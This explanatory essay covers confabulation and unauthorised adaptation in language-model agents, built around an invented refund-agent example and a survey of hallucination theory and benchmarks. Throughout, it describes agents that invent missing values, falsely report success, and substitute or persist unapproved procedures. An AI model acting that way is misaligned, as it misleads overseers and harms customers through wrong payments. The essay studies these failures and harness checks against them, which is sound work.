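# Confabulation and uncontrolled adaptation in language-model agents that act at machine speed

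## What the two failures are, and what an agent is

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a program trained to continue text, chooses actions such as database queries, file edits and payments, and ordinary software carries them out. Such agents are prone to two failures that are rare in conventional programs. In confabulation, the agent makes a specific, confident claim that is not supported by any information it has received. In uncontrolled adaptation, the agent changes its plan, methods, memory or rules in response to events, without anyone having authorised or checked the change.

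An invented case shows both failures. A retailer uses an agent to issue refunds. For each request, the agent looks up the customer's record, finds the order, checks it against the refund policy and sends the money. It handles many requests at once and issues 100 refunds a minute, averaging $80 each. One day a customer record fails to load. A conventional program would halt with an error because its next instruction needs the missing order number. A careful clerk would ask the customer or a supervisor. The agent could also ask, but it may instead make up an order number in the right format and put it into a payment request. Or it may search by surname, find an account that looks similar and refund that one.

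Inventing the number is confabulation, because the agent supplied a fact it did not have. Refunding the similar account is uncontrolled adaptation, because the procedure called for a refund to an identified customer and the agent refunded the nearest match instead. The two failures often occur together, since an agent that has switched accounts may then report that it found the right customer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, treats both as wrong responses when an essential tool fails. An agent passes if it reports that the tool failed and states that it cannot complete the task, but not if it fabricates the missing information or works around the problem and presents the result as complete.

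*AgentHabit* (2026) sorts agents' responses to missing information into five kinds: asking and waiting, asking while proceeding, proceeding on a flagged assumption, proceeding on an unflagged assumption, and silently leaving out the part the agent cannot do. A flagged assumption is often good enough in a draft report, but in a payment the flag helps only if somebody reads it before the money moves.

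In the experiments in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they did not have, or made up an excuse for not giving one, between 10% and 25% of the time under different prompts. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply declared the failure, and agents that received a clear failure notice reported it honestly. A database that returns "record unavailable" is therefore much safer for the retailer than one that returns an empty record marked as a success. A reply with part of the data may be worse still. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) attributes the most harmful cases to plausible fragments that agents did not question, and finds that most fabrication occurred in runs where the agent had retried the failing call at most once.

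### The agent loop and the harness

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The same steps apply to refunds with little change.

The loop starts with the context, which is the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. Here the context holds the retailer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the customer's message. The model produces either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up customer 5512". Software outside the model executes the call and appends the result to the context. The model then chooses its next action from the longer context. It might search for the order,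 then make a payment. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. A run is the sequence of decisions, actions and results on a task.

The model has no direct access to the database. It has only the text that the software places in its context and what it learned in training. The format Bolin describes labels each item as a tool's output or the model's own, but the values inside a tool call carry no record of where they came from. In a payment request, an order number copied from the database looks the same as one the model made up. Similarly, a closing message such as "I have issued your refund" ends the loop whether or not the refund went through, unless something else checks.

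That something else has to be in the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, carries out its actions and keeps its records. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as "a model plus a harness" and compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming. It finds the same seven parts in all of them: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and ways to extend the harness. The parts vary enormously in size. The smallest harness has about 100 lines of code, and its safety part consists of limits on cost and the number of steps.

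According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness's role also includes determining what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) counts software as a harness only if it includes at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. His motivating case is an agent that meets an obstacle and falsely reports success. He considers a prompt instruction against this the weakest kind of control. In the refund system, ordinary code could check each order number against the order database and refuse the payment if there was no match, however confident the model's text sounded.

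The harness also keeps records. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the company's hosted agents keep a log of every model call, tool call and result. The harness can add to the log but not rewrite it, so an investigator can reconstruct a whole run afterwards. The log is separate from the context, which may have to be shortened in a long run. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and a run with hundreds of tool calls can exceed it. The harness usually handles this by compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. According to Bolin, Codex users once had to start compaction with a command, but the harness now does it automatically when the text passes a set length.

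Summaries omit details, and Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard some whose importance emerges only later. If the refund agent's summary keeps "order 48213, refund approved" but drops the failed lookup, the model continues with no sign that the order number was a guess. The log may still contain the evidence, but it is not part of the model's input.

### Confabulation

The term "confabulation" comes from clinical medicine, where Korsakoff described it in patients with amnesia more than a century ago. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous confabulations, which are associated with dream-like ideas, from "confabulations of embarrassment", which fill a gap in memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces this history and notes that the gap-filling kind draws on real memories that the patient places at the wrong time. Healthy people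 sometimes produce this kind too. When an agent makes up a missing order number, its error resembles the gap-filling kind more than the dream-like kind.

Clinicians also separate patients who say false things from patients who act on them. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an aneurysm ruptured, who was convinced that she worked at the clinic and repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she was certain that a court expected her. Schnider calls this behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. He attributes it to damage in or near the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that normally signals when a thought does not refer to present reality. His patients also failed to correct themselves when events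 contradicted them. The psychiatrist, for example, found no patients waiting but went looking for them again.

Some clinical definitions of confabulation cover both speech and conduct. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* includes "statements or actions" that are unintentionally at odds with a person's history and situation. This broad definition suits agents because they can act on their false statements. If a chatbot invents an order number, the customer may notice, but the same model inside the refund system puts the number into a payment. Acting on false ideas accompanies particular brain damage in patients, whereas whether software acts on a false statement depends on what the harness connects to the model's output.

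*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) finds that people and language models both fill gaps with coherent material, but by fundamentally different mechanisms. A language model produces likely continuations of text and has no memory of personal experience that could be damaged.

The standard reference for the word "confabulation" in AI is the 2024 Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The term also covers output that departs from the input or contradicts the model's earlier statements in the same context. According to NIST, the danger arises mainly when people believe such content and act on it. An agent removes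 this human step, because its harness can execute actions based on false content that no person has read.

NIST's definition requires the content to be wrong, which fits agents imperfectly, because an invented order number might happen to be the right one. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) argues that even a true memory can be confabulated, if it does not depend in the proper way on any earlier representation of the event. The refund agent can be tested similarly. If it would have given the same order number when the database held a different one, it made the number up, and a correct refund was luck. Confabulation in an agent is therefore best defined as producing a specific, confident and unsupported claim where knowledge or evidence is missing, and it requires no intent to deceive.

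The last clause separates confabulation from lying, in which the speaker means to create a false belief. The requirement of a gap separates it from random error. If the record loads properly and the agent transposes two digits, the agent had the evidence but miscopied it. A model that repeats a mistake from its training data is not confabulating either; de Boer and colleagues call such a model misinformed. A refund agent that applies an out-of-date policy from its instructions is also misinformed.

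"Hallucination" is a more familiar and much broader term than "confabulation". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* notes that it has come to cover a vast array of failures, and uses "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. This narrower definition is practical because a tester can repeat a question and check whether the answer changes. However, it would miss a refund agent that fills every gap with the same sample order number from its instructions, because the agent is consistent even though it has no grounds for the number.

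Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to "hallucination" for another reason: it implies perception, and language models perceive nothing. They concede that "confabulation" is less well known and less evocative. Other critics object to both kinds of word. NIST records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that such language, along with talk of models "going rogue", suits technology companies because it draws attention away from human responsibility. This objection also applies to "confabulation", which is a psychiatric term. But the term does at least name a claim with no source, which an investigator can look for in a log without any theory of what goes on in the model.

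### Uncontrolled adaptation

The kind of failure in the refund to the similar-looking account has no standard name yet. The nearest terms are "autonomous substitution" and "wrong adaptation", from *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), which analysed three models in ten simulated tasks. When the database did not contain the company named in the task, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes substituted a similar company, or relaxed the search conditions until they had a plausible answer. The paper describes the behaviour clearly, but it is weak evidence of how often current models do the same, because both models date from 2025.

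Uncontrolled adaptation is broader than substitution and covers any unauthorised and unchecked change that an agent makes to its plan, means, memory or rules in response to events. The refund agent changes its plan if it starts paying before verifying. It changes its means if the refund tool rejects a payment and it sends the money through a general transfer tool. It changes a rule if it starts accepting a matching surname as proof of identity, even though the written policy stays the same.

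Some of these changes end with the task, though their effects may last. Money sent to the wrong account stays there until somebody recovers it. Other changes persist because the agent writes them down. Anthropic describes agents that save notes outside the context and read them later. Barbaste and colleagues found harnesses in which agents maintain a memory across sessions or write their own "skills", which are files of reusable instructions. The refund agent might save the note "if a record does not load, match on surname and postcode". Every later run that reads the note would then start with the altered rule, even if it never encounters a failed lookup like the one that prompted the note.

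Adaptation is much of the reason for using an agent, so it is not itself the fault. When someone renames a database column, a fixed program halts, but an agent can read the error message, inspect the table and correct its query. Anthropic counts recovery from errors among the abilities that let more capable models work more autonomously. If the retailer's main database is down and the agent reads the customer's record from a backup, it works around an obstacle, just as it did when it refunded the similar account. The difference is that the retailer had approved the backup, but nobody had approved paying a different customer.

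The fault therefore lies in adapting without permission or review. An adaptation is under control if someone with the authority to do so has permitted that kind of change in advance, or if a person or independent code checks it before it takes effect. Advance permission is hard to write well because agents adapt most in situations their designers did not foresee. Banning every departure from the procedure would prevent uncontrolled adaptation, but it would also turn the agent back into a conventional program.

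### Machine speed

Whether a check can happen in time depends on how long the action and the review each take. The refund agent completes a refund every 0.6 seconds on average. Suppose a clerk needs 30 seconds to open a case, compare the order with the request and approve the refund. While the clerk reviews one refund, the agent issues 50 more, worth $4,000 in total.

An agent works at machine speed when it acts too fast for a person to review each action before it takes effect. If an agent takes *n* actions a minute and each review takes *t* minutes, full review needs *n* × *t* people working without a break. For example, if a retailer's agent issues 100 refunds a minute and each takes half a minute to review, the retailer needs 50 clerks. With fewer, it must either let some refunds go out unreviewed or make the agent wait.

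Machine speed is thus a property of the whole arrangement, not of the model. Bolin notes that Codex could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, the period between a user's message and the agent's reply. If those calls only read files, or edit a copy that a programmer will inspect before using it, nothing lasting happens before a person has reviewed the work. The same would be true of the refund agent if its payments waited in a queue for approval, but two clerks would then limit it to four refunds a minute.

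## Why a language model answers when it does not know

A retailer that cannot review every refund depends on the model to flag a missing order number, but models often make one up instead. This tendency to guess begins in pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of text to predict each next word. The result is a "base model" that continues any text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding the kinds of answer its developers want. This reduces the guessing, but the usual ways of grading models reward some of what remains.

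### Facts that appear only once

Predicting text well and stating facts correctly are different aims. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates this with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People often write such sentences, so a good predictor must give them some probability. But one that a model generates from scratch is almost certainly false, because the training text does not show who ate what.

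Kalai and Vempala call such facts, like birthdays, arbitrary because no rule produces them. They see no statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because those follow from rules that a model can learn. They use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood. The ones that matter here are confabulations, because they fill a gap in what the model learned.

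To estimate how often a model will invent arbitrary facts, the paper uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is an estimate of the share of facts in any further text that the model has never seen.

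A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, reserves about that much probability for unseen facts. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true, so it spreads the probability over a vast number of candidates, nearly all of them false. With at least 99% probability over possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala prove that

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

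Here *M* is the share of facts that appear exactly once, *F* is the number of facts of the kind in question, *H* is the number of possible falsehoods, and *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training set is large. If half of all posts about lunch report something mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of its statements about lunch.

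The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the world does not change and that nobody prompts the model. These assumptions mostly favour the model, so the result shows that clean data alone would not stop a base model from inventing facts. The proof also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest.

The bound does not explain every kind of invention. Publications usually appear many times, in reference lists, indexes and on their authors' web pages, so few appear only once and the bound is close to zero. Yet made-up references are among the best-known failures of language models, and one group of lawyers paid a $5,000 fine for citing court cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since the same network must store many other kinds of information.

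Another limitation is that this framework defines a "fact" as any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents, according to *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on it. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This would be a serious flaw in a theory of falsehood, but it matters less for confabulation, because an unsupported claim is a confabulation even if it happens to be true.

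### Why generating is harder than checking

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of all kinds. They connect generating text to the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do this indirectly, because it assigns a probability to every statement and a tester can accept those above some threshold.

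Let *V* be the set of plausible statements that are valid and *E* the set of plausible statements that are errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| as their sizes. A valid response may be "I don't know". The test consists half of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half of errors picked at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. If *m* is the share of the test that it misclassifies, then

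error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the total that the training distribution assigns to them.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Each error that the model accepts appears in its output with probability greater than 1/|*E*| but makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to *m*. When the model rejects valid statements, it has given them too little probability and placed the missing probability elsewhere. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability can be on other rejected but valid statements, and at most *δ* on accepted ones, so the rest is on errors.

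Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and that when people write about birthdays like this one, 90% give the date and 10% say they do not know it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". A model that has learned how people write, but not this date, gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets about 0.0025, which is below the threshold of 1/364, or about 0.0027. The model therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up 45% of the test. So *m* is 0.45, *δ* is 0, and the error rate must be at least 0.9 − 2/364, or about 0.89. The model's actual error rate is just under 0.90.

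The example also shows why adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem. The model learns to write "I don't know" as often as people do, and most people who write about a birthday know the date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that removing errors from the training text and including abstentions would leave most hallucinations in place (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*).

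For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result about facts seen once, now with prompts and "I don't know" included. With *s* as the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, and *N* as the number of examples,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

In this formula, |*E*| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a billion training examples, the term in *N* is about half a percentage point. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about *s*, so the bound cannot be much higher. According to the 2026 version, experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between errors, facts seen once and calibration.

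All of this depends on *δ* being small, which we can expect after pretraining. If the model gave its accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling those probabilities up or down together would make it fit the training text better, so training that can make this adjustment tends to remove the gap. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the post-trained model was less so.

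Some errors have a different cause, and better models can avoid them. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Counting letters is hard for language models because they receive text in chunks rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Reasoning cannot recover an order number that is in neither the training text nor the context, because the model has nothing to work it out from and thousands of wrong numbers fit the format.

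### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it only partly succeeds, because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.1 points, while abstaining earns 0. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

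Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined to answer 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

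GPT-5-mini was then told that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's score under the same instruction, and its errors rose to 76.7%. The instruction made the model guess more often but did not change its knowledge. It declined 62 percentage points fewer questions than before but gained only 6 points of accuracy, so roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right.

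The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The question sets a confidence target *t*, such as 0.9, and tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that answers with confidence *p* therefore scores, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

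This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 0.9 the penalty is 9, so a guess with 80% confidence scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 on average.

| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Average score, 10% confidence | Average score, 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The 2026 version has the correct figure.)

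A target of 0 reproduces ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The appropriate target depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up what an acronym stands for with making up a lift's capacity limit. An agent about to send a payment faces the same calculation, with money instead of points. Penalties for errors are an old idea in exams. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, and to do this in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on rather than in separate hallucination tests, which few leaderboards include.

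The 2026 paper tests how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard, in which the model answers a question twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a penalty of 1. A developer would therefore reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they also counted errors.

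When the question included the scoring rule, all four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each model without the safeguard had a negative average score, so it would have done better to decline every question. Telling a model the penalty for errors changes its behaviour but does not make its confidence accurate.

The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy penalises caution. It varied the instructions and the scoring but not the training, so it does not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers pursuing high accuracy scores. The paper notes that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, even though most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Developers evidently respond to other pressures too. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, for instance, rank a wrong answer as worse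 than no answer.

### A default to decline

The statistics and the grading explain why guessing might persist, but not what determines whether a network answers a particular question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, the researchers' employer. The researchers built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how features strengthened or weakened one another on a given prompt. They then changed the strength of selected features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the tracing predicted.

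The first example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. Without the usual conversation format, Haiku acts like a base model, and it completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". In a conversation, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

The tracing suggested that this model declines to answer by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a person addresses the assistant. Another group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the first. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress both groups, allowing the model to answer.

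The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The mechanism seems to fail when a model recognises a person's name and answers on that basis without knowing the fact requested. Asked, without any intervention, to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it said that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed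 these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those successes. The approximate copy does not fully match the original network. Unexpectedly, strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many effects appeared only when the researchers pushed features far beyond their normal strength. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used a related method and also found features for known and unknown entities that affect a model's estimate of whether it can answer. That makes the general idea more credible, but it does not show that the much larger models of late 2026 work the same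 way.

The study tested whether the model recognised names from its training, not how it handled records that a tool had placed in its context. A half-loaded customer record might make a case look familiar enough to switch off the model's tendency to decline, which would fit the finding that plausible fragments lead to the most harmful fabrications. The Haiku experiments did not test this conjecture.

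### Whether such errors are inevitable

Kalai and Vempala reject the claim that their result makes hallucination permanent, although the word "must" in their paper's title suggests it and other writers have argued for it. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes a false statement. The inequality allows this because the program does not write the way people write, which makes it badly calibrated in the relevant sense, with a large *δ*. The theorem constrains models that imitate their training text, and post-training can move a model away from imitation.

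OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives a simpler version of the reply, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. This is correct, but a model could avoid all errors by declining every question. A useful model has to answer when it knows and decline when it doesn't, so it must judge its own confidence well. The four models that scored below zero under high penalties could all abstain and had been told when to, but they were overconfident.

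Knowing more can make it harder for a model to judge whether it can answer a question. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough.

Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, which shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer can therefore avoid errors by letting the model leave more questions unanswered, but cannot expect a general-purpose model to have both complete coverage and no errors.

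A refund agent can avoid inventing answers more easily than a general-purpose chatbot can, because a clerk can take the cases it declines and the correct order number exists in a database. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors that can be checked against a source, since a filter could remove them. An invented order number therefore reaches a payment only when no check blocks it. But access to the database does not by itself remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

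### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, separately measures a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess. It asks difficult factual questions about business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than declining or giving a partial answer. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

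On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. Together these figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. So when Fable 5.2 does not produce the correct answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. The same calculation for two earlier leaders in accuracy, from results that Artificial Analysis published earlier in 2026, gives this comparison:

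| Model (highest effort setting) | Benchmark version | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Wrong answers have fallen by two thirds, but the share of questions declined or partly answered has hardly changed, so most of the improvement comes from models being able to answer more questions correctly. The comparison probably understates the improvement, because version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as correct ones.

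Other models guess far less. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%. Its net score is no higher than the third-best result, 64, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. It answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2 but gives far fewer wrong answers, at most about 4 per 100 questions. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis found on version 1 was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. This fits OpenAI's point that declining may be easy for a model with little knowledge.

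Newer models are not always more cautious. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* notes that Claude Fable 5 came first in accuracy on the benchmark but only 15th in avoiding hallucination. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when it has no sources to consult. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on a different set of hard questions, without web search, the earlier Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the other 27% wrong.

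These tests measure recall from training, so their rates do not predict how often an agent will invent a value after a failed database lookup. They show that the best model for one purpose may be a poor choice for another. With a penalty of 1 for each error, Fable 5.2 leads. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.9, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per hundred questions, while a model that declined every question would score zero. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the questions stated that penalty. The four models in the 2026 experiment declined more often when the penalty was stated, but they still scored below zero.

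## Where invented facts enter an agent's work

A model can make something up whenever it writes text, and an agent's model writes tool calls and notes as well as answers. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey of research on such errors, distinguish five types by the step of the loop at which they arise. The refund system could suffer from all of them:

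| Type | Step of the loop | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Working out the goal and a plan | A customer complains about one broken cup, and the agent plans to refund the whole order. |
| Execution | Writing the tool call | The context contains no order number, so the agent makes one up. |
| Perception | Reading the result | The payment service returns a blank reply, and the agent reads it as a confirmation. |
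| Memorisation | Carrying information forward | After a restart, the agent believes it still owes money to a customer it has already paid. |
| Communication | Passing messages to other agents | The agent tells a bookkeeping agent that a supervisor approved the refund, but no supervisor saw it. |

A false closing message to the customer, such as "your refund is on its way" after a payment has failed, does not fit neatly into any of the survey's five types, because the communication type covers messages between agents. Researchers have measured this error more than most.

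Lin and colleagues describe the loop with a "belief state" *b*, the agent's picture of a world that it can observe only in part. From *b* and the goal *g* the agent forms a plan *p*, and from *b* and *p* it forms an action *a*:

*p* = Φ(*b*, *g*), *a* = *E*(*b*, *p*)

Here Φ is the agent's reasoning and *E* is the step that turns a plan into a tool call. The belief state *b* appears in both formulas, so a false belief can make both the plan and the action wrong even if the agent reasons correctly from it. The result of the action then feeds into the next belief state, so the error can persist.

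The survey uses "hallucination" broadly. A plan that leaves out the policy check counts as one, although the agent need not have invented anything.

### Invented actions and merely wrong ones

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as action based on fabricated or misperceived information. It calls an action wrong if it leads to a bad or failed outcome for any reason. Opening the wrong page because the agent does not know the software is wrong but not hallucinated, as is refunding a delivery charge because the agent misunderstands the policy. Clicking a button that does not exist or refunding a non-existent order is hallucinated. The paper treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones, which leaves out inventions that happen to be correct.

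The benchmark draws on agent runs in six existing test environments, including simulated websites, a simulated office and programming tasks. It covers six situations in which agents repeatedly invented things: a question the agent has no information to answer, a screen that fails to change as expected, an impossible goal, unclear instructions, a history that already contains repeated or mistaken actions, and a distracting pop-up.

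In one case, an agent had to send password messages to two colleagues. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but its click failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

Agents rarely follow the same path twice, which makes such errors hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze each run just before the critical step and saved the full context the model would see. They kept a step only if this context contained enough evidence for a correct decision, and they discarded failures with other causes, such as ignorance of the software. Each tested model receives the saved context and chooses one action. A second model, o4-mini, scores the action 2 if it is faithful to the context, 1 if inconclusive and 0 if hallucinated.

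Among the models with complete results, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a lower rate, 26%, but its results were incomplete because some of the saved contexts were too long for it. Impossible goals were the hardest for most models, with rates between 41% and 65%, while pop-ups misled no model more than 15% of the time.

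These figures are a baseline from 2025, and they overstate how often agents invent things in ordinary work, because every test case is a point at which invention is likely. The scoring is also imperfect, as o4-mini agreed with human judges about 76% of the time on a sample of 160 cases. The benchmark's more durable contribution is its method, which lets a researcher present the same decision to a model repeatedly.

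### Invented arguments

A tool call contains the name of a tool, the names of its arguments and their values, and a model can make up any of these. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts each kind of fabrication separately. If no available tool suits the request, any call counts as a hallucination, and only making no call is correct.

The distinction matters because a harness can easily catch some inventions. It has a list of the tools and their arguments, so it can reject a call that uses a nonexistent tool or an unknown argument. An invented order number in the right format would pass this check.

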